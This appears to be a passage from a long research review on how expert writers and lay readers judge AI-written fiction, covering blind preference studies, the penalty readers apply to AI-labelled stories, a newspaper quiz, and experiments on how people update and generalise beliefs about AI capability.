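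The novelist Vauhini Vara has described a similar experience. She persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete against a model fine-tuned on her work, and even Karan Mahajan, a novelist and longtime friend who knew her writing well, couldn't tell her passages from the AI's. In the conversation published by Literary Hub, she said she was "horrified" but also "fascinated". She could imagine AI imitating her first novel, because it had absorbed that book. But she prided herself on doing something new in every project, and the model's ability to imitate a book she hadn't yet published hurt her sense of originality.

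Vara's account is informal, and she chose some of her own passages because she thought they might pass for AI. This made her friends' mistakes more likely, though it doesn't explain why the model's passages sounded like her. Her case suggests that these reactions aren't limited to early-career writers.

### How far the interviews support a change of belief

The writers described their earlier beliefs about AI from memory. The first interview question was about their views on AI, but they had already received the spreadsheet by then.

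The writers' opinions of the prose are better documented than their earlier doubts about AI, which they recalled afterwards. Each writer chose the AI excerpts blind and wrote down why. If a writer praised an excerpt's humour during the judging and later concluded that AI could be funny, she had recorded that praise before she knew who wrote the excerpt.

The spreadsheet is a more serious problem because the researchers showed the writers only AI's wins. Most experts had preferred the AI text for quality in 82 of the 240 pairs, or about a third, so a writer who took 15 wins out of 15 as typical would have greatly overestimated AI. The selection matters less for claims about what AI can do. One good example can refute the belief that AI can't write with irony, however many bad examples the researchers left out. One example can't show that AI usually writes with irony, but the writer who made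 the remark about irony didn't claim that.

The study shows that some trained writers revised their beliefs about AI, but it doesn't establish how common this was. The researchers quote two writers on capability reassessment and say that others echoed them, but they don't say how many. They also give no totals for the column in which writers could disagree with the verdicts. Seven of the original 28 writers weren't interviewed, and they could have been the most upset or the least interested.

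The interviews could have encouraged such remarks. Chakrabarty had worked on the AI entries himself, and one of his prepared questions was about what it meant "that an AI could create something you found compelling". A polite interviewee might accept that premise and sound more impressed than she was. The remark about irony is harder to explain this way, since none of the prepared questions mentioned irony or humour.

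How the researchers produced the text also affects what the writers learned about AI. Fine-tuned models sometimes made grammatical mistakes or left out part of the required content. According to the companion study, the researchers regenerated excerpts with missing content and had GPT-4o correct errors, awkward phrasing and logical slips. They describe this clean-up only for the AI text. AI still wrote the prose, but the writers did not see the models' first drafts.

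The human writers had disadvantages too. MFA programmes encourage students to find their own voice, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon accept that their writers may not have been especially good mimics. The writers received twenty sample excerpts with their instructions, while each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's books. These are good reasons to doubt that AI writes better than trained writers in general. They matter less to the writers' change of mind, because an AI passage can be funny or ironic even if the human passage it was compared with was weak.

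In an interview for the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon said he was most surprised by how much the outcome depended on the way his team had used the models. The writers' spreadsheets mixed prompted and fine-tuned excerpts, and most of the writers' quoted remarks are about AI in general, so some of them may have credited ordinary chatbots with a fine-tuned model's writing.

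Copying could also explain the quality of the prose. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, can reproduce long stretches of published books from memory. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked the excerpts for copied text and replaced any that repeated the original passage, so the judges were unlikely to be simply admiring the original author's sentences.

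The excerpts were also very short. In *a simple question about ai and art*, the writer Mauk asks why nearly all attempts to show that AI can make literature use short excerpts and models trained to imitate particular professionals. FlowingData's *ai or human writing passages* (2026) discusses a *New York Times* quiz in which readers chose between AI and human passages. It says that isolated passages don't need sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably still favour human writers.

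Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that a short excerpt isolates voice and style, which a writer has to sustain in any longer work. This is a reasonable defence of testing sentences, but a novelist also has to decide what happens, and the instructions had already specified that. The Saunders imitation is funny partly because of its premise, a would-be assassin arguing with his conscience, and that premise came from Saunders. The human contestant had the same premise, so the contest was fair in this respect. But a writer who credits AI with understanding irony may be crediting it with some of the original author's irony.

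Newer models still have trouble with some of what the excerpts left out. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* includes a test of whether a story leaves its mystery unresolved. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored below 8%, compared with 32.2% for a model built for writing books. The contest showed that AI can write a good paragraph, but a writer could still reasonably doubt that it can write a good novel.

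Finally, the models in the contest are now old. The finding most likely to be out of date is that experts preferred human writing to prompted AI in 82.7% of pairs, because it is based on three models from 2024. The writers' expectations date from the same period. *Fabula* lists complaints that writers made about AI prose in research published in 2024, including repetition, clichés, a lack of subtext, and endings that were predictable and moralising. A writer who still expected prose like that had to revise her beliefs a lot when she read the Saunders imitation.

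## How ordinary readers respond to strong AI stories

The trained writers mostly preferred human work until the researchers fine-tuned the models. Readers with no training in writing often like an ordinary chatbot's stories as much as a person's, and sometimes more. They also rate a story lower when they believe AI wrote it, so it is hard to tell from their ratings what they think AI can do.

### The Villanova experiments

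Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested both tendencies in *Bot or not* (2026), published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. Marketplace presented the same research in December, so its coverage isn't a separate finding.

In the first experiment, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. The researchers told half the participants that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had written it. Participants then rated the story's quality and how absorbing they found it.

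Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that AI stories scored 6% higher than human stories for quality and 8% higher for engagement, and that believing a human wrote the story added about 3%. AI stories falsely labeled as human-written received the highest ratings. If the two effects add up, correctly labeled AI stories would still score roughly 3% higher for quality than correctly labeled human stories.

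The label result is more reliable than the comparison between AI and human writing, because the same stories appeared under both labels. That comparison depends on which six stories the researchers used. With 1,682 readers, they could measure opinion of those six quite precisely, but three stories are a tiny sample of human fiction, and one much better human story might have reversed the ranking.

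Weisberg has suggested that the AI stories did well because they were clearer and usually stated their themes outright, while the human authors left readers to infer them. Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who wasn't involved, made a related point to the press, comparing the models to an average, inoffensive person who can appeal to almost anyone. Someone reading one story in an online survey may welcome a stated theme that an MFA graduate would probably consider a fault.

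In two further experiments, 905 adults read a pair of stories on the same theme, one by a person and one by ChatGPT, and said which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The paper's abstract describes participants as no better than chance, which is true of both results. But if the two groups were of similar size, 39% is far too low to be explained by chance. Most readers in that experiment took the AI story for the human one, perhaps because they followed the rule described earlier and credited the better story to a person.

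People who reported more experience with AI guessed better. Familiarity with fiction didn't help, and Il Foglio quotes Weisberg as saying that people who claimed a literary background were less accurate. These are correlations based on self-reports, but the German experiment by Appel and colleagues offers some support for the link with AI experience. In that experiment, heavy chatbot users suspected AI more strongly when AI had written the story, while light users suspected AI and human stories equally.

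### Where the results disagree

Readers in Appel and colleagues' study found the AI stories less absorbing, the opposite of the Villanova result. The difference was small (d = 0.21, 95% CI 0.01 to 0.41), and the confidence interval barely excludes zero. Readers enjoyed the two kinds of story equally and found them equally thought-provoking.

The older model, GPT-3.5, is one likely reason for the disagreement, and the number of stories may be another. Appel and colleagues used 200 stories, so a few unusually good or bad ones couldn't decide the outcome. That gives their study the better sample of each kind of writing, though the Villanova study is a better guide to how a more recent reader reacts. Appel and colleagues also cite an experiment by Raffloer and Green in which readers enjoyed AI romance and science fiction more than stories by graduate students, so genre may matter too.

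Readers in one small study rated two AI stories about as highly as one by a famous author. For *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, Farrell (2026) invited volunteers to the public library in Mortara, his home town in northern Italy, to read three complete stories. One was by Alberto Moravia, from a collection published in 1954, and ChatGPT-4o wrote the other two to resemble it in plot and style. Farrell didn't mention AI beforehand. The 18 readers who rated all three gave Moravia's story an average of 6.83 out of 10 and the AI stories 7.33 and 7.42.

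With so few readers, gaps of that size could easily be chance. AI stories took 16 of the 22 first places (some readers had ties), or 73%, but this is only slightly more than the 67% or so expected from readers with no preference, since two of the three entries were by AI. Farrell had also picked AI stories that people in his earlier studies often mistook for human work. The experiment does suggest that casual readers had no great objection to either AI story. One reader thought Cesare Pavese might have written one of them, while Moravia's own story reminded a reader of Nick Hornby.

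The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran a larger informal test on his blog. He and three other established authors wrote stories of about 350 words, and ChatGPT 5 wrote four more. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, 964 readers rated them. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers preferred the AI stories and couldn't reliably tell which were which. Fans of a fantasy novelist presumably read a lot of fantasy, so inexperience probably doesn't explain the result. The length may explain it better, since 350 words leave novelists little room to do what they are good at.

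### What an AI label does to a rating

Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 participants to measure how much an AI label lowers readers' ratings of a text (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*). Most of the texts were poems or stories by ChatGPT. Some readers were told that AI had written the text, and others that a poet or a participant in an earlier study had. Ratings averaged 6.2% lower under the AI label, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*.

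The researchers spent much of their work trying to remove the penalty, first by varying the writing. It made no consistent difference whether the text was a poem or prose, whether it was in the first or third person, or whether the subject was sad or cheerful. In one experiment the penalty was smaller for stories about aliens, consistent with the earlier finding that an AI label does little harm to science fiction, but this difference disappeared when the researchers tested it again.

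Similarly, when they gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, the penalty grew in one experiment but not in two repeats. With 16 experiments, many with several measures, a few results like these will turn up by chance, so the repeats were worth running.

Readers still rated stories lower when they believed AI was involved, even if they were asked to judge coherence instead of artistry or if AI was presented as a person's tool. The last experiment used five prizewinning stories from a magazine competition held between 2018 and 2022, so weak AI prose can't explain the low ratings. Compared with readers who believed a person had written the story unaided, those who believed AI had written it alone rated it 0.393 lower on the researchers' measure of appeal, and those who believed a person had written it with AI rated it 0.390 lower.

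Low expectations of AI don't explain this very well. Someone working with AI can throw out its bad sentences, so a reader worried only about quality should penalise the collaboration less than work by AI alone. But the reader might suspect that only a weak writer would want the help.

The researchers attribute the lower ratings to a perceived lack of authenticity. In every experiment where they measured it, readers found the text less authentic under the AI label, and this difference statistically accounted for the lower ratings. But in several experiments, how much emotional ability readers credited to the author could also account for them, and that sounds much more like a belief about capability. Neither analysis settles the cause, because readers gave all these answers after reading, and someone who disliked a story could easily call its author inauthentic and unfeeling as a result.

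The experiment with articles praising AI is better evidence because the researchers tried to change the belief directly. They had checked in advance that their article on AI's emotional abilities raised people's opinion of those abilities. Readers who saw it before the story marked the story down for an AI label about as much as readers who saw an article on quantum computing. If a low opinion of AI's abilities were the main cause of this penalty, even a shallow change of opinion should have reduced it a little.

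### Whether the penalty is fading

Raj and colleagues found the penalty in their first experiments, in March 2023, and still found it in June 2024, so it outlasted the novelty of ChatGPT. Berg called it "sticky". But the texts, questions and models kept changing from one experiment to the next, so a slow decline in its size could have gone unnoticed.

Other teams have found a penalty for the AI label before and since. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* describes an experiment by Chu and Liu, published in 2024, that swapped the labels on human and AI stories much as Sears and Weisberg did. In the newer Villanova study, the human label was worth about 3%. The two teams used different stories and asked different questions, so the drop from 6.2% doesn't show that the penalty has halved. To find out, someone would have to repeat one of the 2023 experiments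 with the same texts. The researchers don't know whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common.

### Ratings, reading time and money

Readers give up nothing when they rate a story lower. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested whether people would also give up less for a story with an AI label. This is the experiment, mentioned earlier, that used an imitation of Jason Brown. In December 2024, 654 Americans read Brown's biography and then the first part of a story about a professor struggling with his novel and with a student's use of AI. Half of them learned that ChatGPT had written the story, and the other half believed Brown had.

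The story broke off as the professor began his reply to the student. To read the ending, participants could offer part of a 50-cent bonus and up to six minutes of typing work. The researchers then chose money or work at random and drew an amount. Anyone who had offered at least that much gave only the drawn amount and got the ending. Under this rule, people do best by offering exactly what the ending is worth to them, because a lower offer risks missing it at an amount they would have accepted, and a higher one risks giving more than it is worth to them.

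The AI label lowered the ratings by 0.28 standard deviations, with the largest drops for authenticity, literary merit and atmosphere. It barely changed what people offered, with gaps of 0.2 cents in money and 0.04 minutes in work, and it reduced reading time by only about 2%.

The contrast between ratings and offers may be smaller than it looks. Across the whole sample, a rating one standard deviation higher went with an offer 4.8 cents higher, so a drop of 0.28 standard deviations in ratings should lower the average offer by only about 1.3 cents. The paper's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way, so the experiment could have missed a drop of that size. The results rule out a large loss of interest in AI stories, but readers may still have meant their ratings and made slightly lower offers because of them.

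People may also have read the two versions differently. Those who saw the AI label were 6.6 percentage points less likely to remember who had said a particular line and 8.5 points more likely to predict that the professor would eventually use AI himself. They also expected him to be happier with the result. Abel and Johnson take this as a sign that readers expected AI to slant the plot in its own favour, which is a belief about the content of AI writing rather than its quality.

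Afterwards, 36.6% of participants said they would have paid more for human writing, or less had they known the writing was AI's, but the label had made almost no difference to this group's offers either. Their most common reasons were that human writing is more meaningful (81.1%), that writers need to earn a living (63.9%) and that AI raises ethical or environmental concerns (32.5%). Someone could give either of the last two reasons and still think that AI writes superbly.

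All of these offers came from people who were already halfway through a story. Someone in a bookshop who sees an AI label may never open the book, and the experiment can't show how often that would happen.

### A quiz with 86,000 readers

On March 9, 2026, Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson of *The New York Times* published a quiz that reached far more people than any of these experiments. It had five pairs of short passages, one for each of literary fiction, fantasy, science writing, historical fiction and poetry. In each pair, a human author such as Cormac McCarthy, Ursula K. Le Guin or Carl Sagan wrote one passage and the chatbot Claude wrote the other. Readers picked the passage they thought sounded better.

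The website SmarterX reports that more than 86,000 people took the quiz and that 54% preferred the AI passages. It isn't clear whether the 54% is a share of people or of choices. If it is a share of choices, the average reader picked AI 2.7 times out of five. SmarterX also says readers had to guess which passage was AI's. Ludditus' *I might not be human, after all*, by someone who had just taken the quiz, says that wasn't the task.

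With 86,000 readers, a lead of eight points (54% to 46%) is too large to be chance. But all the readers saw the same five pairs, so the result precisely measures opinion about only those ten passages, and five other pairs could have produced the opposite result. The readers also chose to take the quiz, and they knew that each pair contained one AI passage, so anyone determined to vote for the human writers could try to identify the AI passage and pick the other one.

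The newspaper had also prepared readers for the outcome. Its introduction, which the Cobb County Courier quotes in *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, mentioned several recent blind tests in which many people had preferred AI writing. A reader who believed this had less reason to be surprised by her own score.

People who wrote about the quiz interpreted it differently. SmarterX said the result confirmed what daily users of AI already knew, that "the writing gap has closed". The writer already believed this, so accepting the result required no change of mind. The claim also goes well beyond what a 54% vote on short passages can show. FlowingData accepted that AI output was now close to human work in short passages but remained doubtful about longer ones.

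In *AI and beauty*, Wageman noticed that the quiz asked what she wanted to read, while earlier quizzes had asked whether she could tell what she was reading. She had a "sinking feeling" after the first pair of passages because she was pretty sure which one AI had written.

Others treated their choices as a score. The Cobb County Courier's columnist "got 60 percent right", although a question about taste has no right answer. The title of the Ludditus post is a joke based on the same assumption. The newspaper encouraged this by telling people who mostly chose the human passages that they were either sharply attuned to great writing or lucky. A reader who thinks it is a mistake to prefer AI writing can treat her own preference for it as a fact about her taste and leave her opinion of AI unchanged.

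### The objections to the quiz

mleddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, picked the human passage three times out of five and raised several objections. The most important concerns how the newspaper made the pairs. It had asked AI to choose a strong piece of existing writing and then to write its own version. So Claude picked its own opponents, and in mleddy's view not all of them were especially good.

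This complaint is fair even if Claude didn't choose weak passages on purpose, though it is hard to say how much it matters. A short excerpt from a novel depends on the pages around it and loses something when it appears alone in a quiz. Claude wrote its passages to stand alone at that length. It also worked from the human passage, so it didn't have to find a subject. Together, these advantages could account for a lead of eight points.

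mleddy also objected that one of the human passages would be familiar to anyone who reads modern American poetry. Most people who recognise a famous poem will know that a person wrote it, and many will choose it for that reason. Without those readers, AI's share would probably have been higher.

The remaining complaints are mainly about wording. mleddy disliked the headline's question about who the better writer was, and denied that AI has a "voice" at all. Ludditus disputed the genre names. None of these objections could have changed which passage a reader liked. But the headline's question was broader than the quiz could test, since being a better writer involves more than producing the better-sounding paragraph.

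The objections limit what we can conclude from the quiz about AI and human writers in general. They give much less reason to keep believing that AI can't write an attractive paragraph, because a reader who chose Claude's passage over McCarthy's has seen Claude write one, regardless of how the newspaper got the McCarthy passage.

### What readers came to believe

In The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), Weisberg says that "public assumptions" about AI are increasingly out of date. She argues that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing takes emotional understanding and lived experience. The abstract of *Bot or not* also says that AI can produce human-level creative work but that people don't perceive it as capable of this.

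She may well be right, but the support for this is indirect. The label effect is weak evidence, since readers may have been marking the story down for lacking a human author. The 39% accuracy is better evidence, because readers who take the AI story for the human one presumably expect AI writing to be different, and probably worse. Appel and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their readers rated whether a professional had written the story before any question mentioned AI. Those who later suspected AI more strongly had tended to give lower ratings for professional authorship (a correlation of −0.43). Those stories date from 2023, and readers' expectations of AI writing may have changed since.

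None of this shows whether anyone's belief changed. Most participants in the label experiments saw a text under one label and rated it once. Even if all these readers had come to think between 2023 and 2024 that AI writes as well as a good novelist, they might still have felt cheated by a story no person wrote, and the penalty could have stayed the same. Raj and colleagues asked about AI's cognitive and emotional abilities in some experiments, but only after the reading, so there are no earlier answers to compare.

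Readers who prefer an AI story without knowing its source may not think better of AI as a result. A Villanova participant who loved an AI story falsely labeled as human had, as far as she knew, read a good human author, so her opinion of human writers might have risen instead. Readers who read a prizewinning human story labeled as AI had a false reason to think better of AI. Experiments with false labels can therefore push beliefs about AI's capability in either direction.

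Farrell came close to observing how readers react when they learn that AI wrote a story they have read. After his readers in Mortara had sealed their answers in envelopes, he told them that AI had written two of the three stories. He did this to satisfy their curiosity, and he doesn't report what they said.

Lawrence responded to the result of his own test by saying, "I hate that AI can do this." He had written one of the losing side's stories, so he had good reason to dispute the result, but he acknowledged the AI's ability even though he hated it. If a questionnaire had asked only how he felt about AI fiction, his answers would have suggested that he hadn't changed his mind.

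## How far beliefs about AI move, and how far they spread to other tasks

Lawrence didn't say how often he thought AI would write stories that good. Probability theory has a simple rule for how far a belief about such a success rate should move as new cases come in.

### A rule for revising a success rate

Suppose a reader is about to see some blind comparisons between an AI story and a human one. A comparison counts as a success if the AI story wins, and she expects AI to win 20% of the time. The rule is:

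posterior = (S × prior + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

S measures how firmly a reader holds her prior, expressed as a number of past cases. If S is 10, she holds her prior of 20% as firmly as if she had already watched ten comparisons and seen AI win two. If AI then wins five comparisons in a row, she has in effect seen seven wins in fifteen, so her posterior should be 47%. If she moves only half as far as the rule requires, she gets to 33%.

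The result depends heavily on S:

| What the prior of 0.20 is worth | Belief after five AI wins | Belief if she moves half as far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 past cases | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 10 past cases | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 50 past cases | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Someone who tried a chatbot once and disliked its poem might be in the first row, while an editor who has read AI submissions for two years might be in the last. The editor would be right to revise her beliefs less.

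Researchers can estimate S by asking a person what she would believe after one success and after one failure. Under the rule, her two answers differ by 1/(S + 1). The reader with an S of 10 should say 27% and 18%, a gap of one eleventh.

One good story raises her estimate by only seven points. The doubter in the earlier example went from 10% to 53% after a single story because she was considering just two possible rates. The rule for success rates allows every rate in between, so belief moves more gradually. A sudden reassessment is therefore easier to explain in someone who thinks that AI either can write or can't.

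### Who picked the examples

The rule assumes the cases are a fair sample. Suppose a friend runs the comparisons and forwards only the ones AI wins. If he runs enough of them, he can send her five wins whether AI wins 10% of the time or 90%. The five wins prove that AI can win, but she can't infer much from them about how often it does. If he adds that the five came from 100 comparisons, she learns that AI won at least 5% of them.

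The trained writers were in a similar position, since Chakrabarty and Dhillon showed each of them 15 judgments that had all favored AI. A writer with a prior of 0.20 and an S of 10 who took these as typical would have moved to 0.68. AI had won about a third of the pairs overall, so a fair sample of 15 would have had roughly five wins and moved the same writer to 0.28. Even if she had moved only half as far in response to the selected wins, she would have reached 0.44, which is still well above 0.28.

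Showing that AI can ever do this therefore takes different evidence from showing how often it does. One ironic excerpt was enough to settle the first question for the writer quoted earlier, but the second requires looking at the failures too. A sample can also be skewed toward failures. Someone who knows AI prose mainly from the passages people mock online has seen a selection of bad writing, and even a very large selection can't show that AI never writes well.

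People who see strong writing from one AI may expect it from others too, even though an ordinary chatbot may not match a fine-tuned model. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 studies with 3,724 people on failures in government services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had made a mistake, and then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one person to another. The researchers suggest this is because people see AI systems as a more uniform group than human beings.

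This could explain why most of the trained writers' quoted remarks were about AI in general, even though the researchers had used several models in different ways. But Longoni and colleagues studied failures, and people might not generalize as readily from a success, particularly now that many know several chatbots by name.

### Updating at about half the expected rate

In the experiments that measure belief updating most closely, participants saw AI check grammar, answer exam questions, draw diagrams or guess ages from photographs, rather than write fiction. These tasks mostly have a right answer, whereas readers of fiction have to judge for themselves whether AI has succeeded. Readers also rarely see thirty AI stories in a row. The general patterns are therefore more likely to apply to fiction than the exact figures.

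Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 Americans three tasks to do with an AI assistant. Participants looked for grammatical errors, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

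Each task had ten rounds, for 7,200 rounds in all. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and said how likely the AI was to be right next time. Before each task, they also said what they would believe after one right answer and after one wrong answer from the AI, which the researchers used to estimate S.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. The main estimate was 0.52 of the full step, and looser criteria for whose answers to include lowered it only to between 0.47 and 0.49. The estimate of S came from participants' own predictions, so in effect they revised their beliefs less than they had said they would.

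Psychologists call this conservative updating, and they found it in many other settings long before chatbots. It is therefore one of the results more likely to hold for fiction. If it does, a reader who sees several good AI stories will raise her opinion of AI, but by less than the stories justify. The figure of one half is less likely to apply, because nobody scores a short story as right or wrong.

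### Most reports did not move

An average of one half could mean that everyone moves half the full distance, or that half of the group moves the full distance and the rest don't move.

In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their data and found that in 67.3% of rounds, participants reported exactly the same belief after seeing the result as before. Across all the rounds the researchers could analyse, people moved 0.49 of the full step. Among the reports that changed, the figure was 0.95.

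Larger surprises made a change more likely. Surprise is the difference between what a person expected and what happened, so if someone gave the AI a 20% chance of answering correctly and it did, the surprise was 80 points. With other factors held constant, the odds of a change were 3.8 times as high with the largest possible surprise as with none.

This fits the trained writers' accounts quite well. A writer might read many competent but unremarkable AI texts without thinking better of AI, then change her mind after reading a passage that is funny in a way she had thought impossible. Such moments would be harder to explain if beliefs always moved a little with each text.

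But it doesn't prove that beliefs change suddenly, because the researchers saw only what people reported. If a reader's opinion of AI rises by two points with every good story, but she rounds her answers to the nearest ten, her answers will stay the same for several stories and then jump. Tired or bored participants may also leave the slider where it was. The 0.95 is based only on reports that moved, which is bound to make people look more responsive.

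Most of the changes weren't dramatic either. Among reports that changed, seeing the AI succeed instead of fail made a difference of about 19 points. Someone whose estimate moves that far probably wouldn't call it a shock.

Some participants never changed their answer in all thirty rounds, even though their surprises were about as large as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their beliefs were off by 29.5 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the others. If some readers of fiction are like this, they may report no change even in a study that gives them more and better AI stories.

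### From one task to the next

Biswas and colleagues also measured carryover, which is how much a belief formed on one task influences the belief about the next. Participants who finished a task with a belief 10 points higher than another participant's tended to start the next task about 3 points higher. In a simpler analysis, the difference was about 4 points.

Temperament could produce part of this link, because someone who trusts machines will give high answers on every task. The researchers found that people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of trust in automation started with beliefs about 8 points higher. Their main analysis allowed for stable differences between people, but the random order of the tasks gives better evidence, because chance decided whether a participant had just worked with a good assistant or a bad one. When the researchers left people's stated beliefs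 out of the analysis, the assistant's earlier accuracy predicted what participants expected next, which temperament can't explain.

The researchers seem too strict in treating any carryover as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. Participants believed they were working with the same AI throughout, and how a system does on one task is usually some evidence of how it will do on another. They also took the change of task into account, adjusting upwards from where they had ended the previous task by 7 to 9 points more when they moved on to travel or pictures than when they moved on to grammar.

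Seeing AI write strong fiction is likely to raise people's expectations of it on other tasks, and some of that increase would be sensible. The magazine editor's belief that AI could write an acceptable ghost story rose from 10% to 60%. If the experiment's ratio applied to her, her expectations for the next task would rise by 15 to 20 points. That could be reasonable if the task were writing a love story, but it would be hard to justify for checking a contract. However, the ratio comes from differences between people, so it may not apply when one person's belief rises by 50 points.

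### The human generalization function

Carryover suggests that people form one overall impression of an AI system. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied carryover between individual questions. Their "human generalization function" describes what a person expects of a model on one question after seeing how it answered another.

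Participants in the study estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a second question and could revise their estimate for the first. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of AI, with subjects ranging from literature and law to logic puzzles. Even on literature questions, participants judged whether a model would get the right answer, not how well it wrote.

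In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people's estimates didn't change. This is usually sensible, since a correct answer about a television comedy tells you little about whether the model can do arithmetic. The researchers trained a small language model to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and used more of those pairs in later rounds. The resulting 18,972 examples contain far more changes of belief than random pairs would have.

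The changes were partly predictable. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, the small model identified the first about 81% of the time. For example, it predicted that people who saw AI get a chemistry question wrong would expect it to do worse on a question about metabolism.

These results don't necessarily conflict with the carryover in the Dutch and German team's experiment. Vafa and colleagues showed people one answer from an unnamed model, whereas Biswas and colleagues had people work with the same assistant for ten rounds and then predict how it would do on a new task. Ten rounds may create a general impression that one answer doesn't. A reader who sees one witty AI paragraph might expect better comic writing from AI but not better tax advice, while a novelist who works with a chatbot every day might start trusting it with both.

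### When a better model leads to worse decisions

Generalising can lead people to misuse a capable model. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. A user who sees that the first model is limited will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. But if the more capable model's success with advanced calculus persuades her to give it all three kinds of problem in equal numbers, it will be wrong a third of the time.

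Real models behaved similarly. After the language model Llama 2 correctly tracked players' positions in a puzzle about a soccer match, people expected it to solve an almost identical puzzle, but it failed.

The researchers then scored eight models on how well their answers matched people's expectations. GPT-4 ranked first when they assumed a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely to be right than wrong. It ranked last when they assumed a user who insists on 99% confidence, because misplaced confidence lowers that score sharply. But the eight scores at that level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and were based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and predicted human beliefs, so GPT-4's last place is weak evidence. Whatever the ranking, a model's successes can mislead people about where it will fail.

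Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume whatever is hard for a human is also hard for AI. Human difficulty is a good guide when judging human students. Suppose a strong student solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak student solves 80% and 10%. You meet one of them, with a 50% chance that it is the strong student. Seeing the student solve an easy problem raises that chance only to 54%, while seeing them solve a hard one raises it to 86%. Failing an easy problem lowers the chance to 20%, and failing a hard one lowers it only to 31%.

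They tested this with school mathematics problems and ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but its success was almost unrelated to how hard people found them. In the belief-updating part of the experiment, 809 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw how it had done on another one, and estimated again.

Participants reasoned as if ChatGPT were a student. Success on a problem that nearly everyone fails raised their estimates about 13 points more than success on one that nearly everyone solves, judging by the paper's figures. Failure on an easy problem lowered their estimates about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

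This result may also hold for fiction. Most people find it much harder to write a paragraph with real style or irony than to avoid explaining a mystery too soon, so someone who sees AI write with style may assume it can also withhold an explanation. But the newer models discussed earlier write good sentences and still have trouble holding back exposition. An editor who commissions a whole novel from an AI because one page impressed them would be making the same mistake as the user with the calculus problems.

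Making an AI seem human may strengthen the tendency. In a second experiment, 117 people assigned two types of mathematics problem to a person or an AI, and learned the result each time. The best choice was to use the AI only for the problems people found hard. After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for both types when it had a name and typed out its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Good fiction may be even more likely to make readers imagine a human mind behind it, although this experiment doesn't show that.

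### Telling people how accurate the AI is

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) varied whether people were told about an AI's overall record, which might correct beliefs based on a few examples. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unknown way in which the AI arrives at its advice.) Each of the 377 participants looked at photographs of 160 people and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. They then saw whether an AI judged the person more likely to be over or under 21, and could revise their answer.

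The researchers told half the participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, and how often it was right for people over and under 21. This made no meaningful difference to how people updated. Most answers in both groups didn't change (78.6% overall).

These beliefs were about a stranger's age, so they are only loosely related to beliefs about what AI can do. A survey at the end was more relevant because it asked how often the AI had been right. The group that had received the information answered 68% on average, and the other group answered 67%. The informed participants' individual guesses were closer to the truth, but their average was still well below the accuracy figure they had been given.

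If readers of fiction are similar, a report that experts preferred AI prose in most comparisons may do little to change their opinion. A story they admired before learning that AI wrote it could do more, since a story is easier to remember than a percentage. These experiments did not compare the two.

People also sometimes seemed to update too much when judging the photographs. Those who were almost sure that someone was under 21 gave an average probability of 2.5% that the person was older, then raised it to 32% when the AI disagreed. Bayes' rule gives only about 7%, using the AI's actual accuracy and assuming that its mistakes were unrelated to the participants' own. Perhaps the participants were less sure than they claimed. Either way, people who update too little on ordinary evidence may still react strongly when something flatly contradicts them, as happened to the writers who had been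 confident that AI couldn't manage style.

### When AI fails later

A reader who has come to think better of AI will eventually read something bad by it. The reader in the first example had seen five wins and raised her estimate from 0.20 to 0.47. Adding one loss should bring it down to 0.44, whether the loss comes first or last. Her belief that AI can sometimes write a winning story shouldn't change.

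People seem somewhat more likely to change their beliefs about AI after it fails than after it succeeds. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on human answers, and it estimated that beliefs change 46% of the time on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that a correct answer was slightly less likely to change beliefs than an equally surprising mistake, although they note that people with very high opinions of the AI had little room to raise them.

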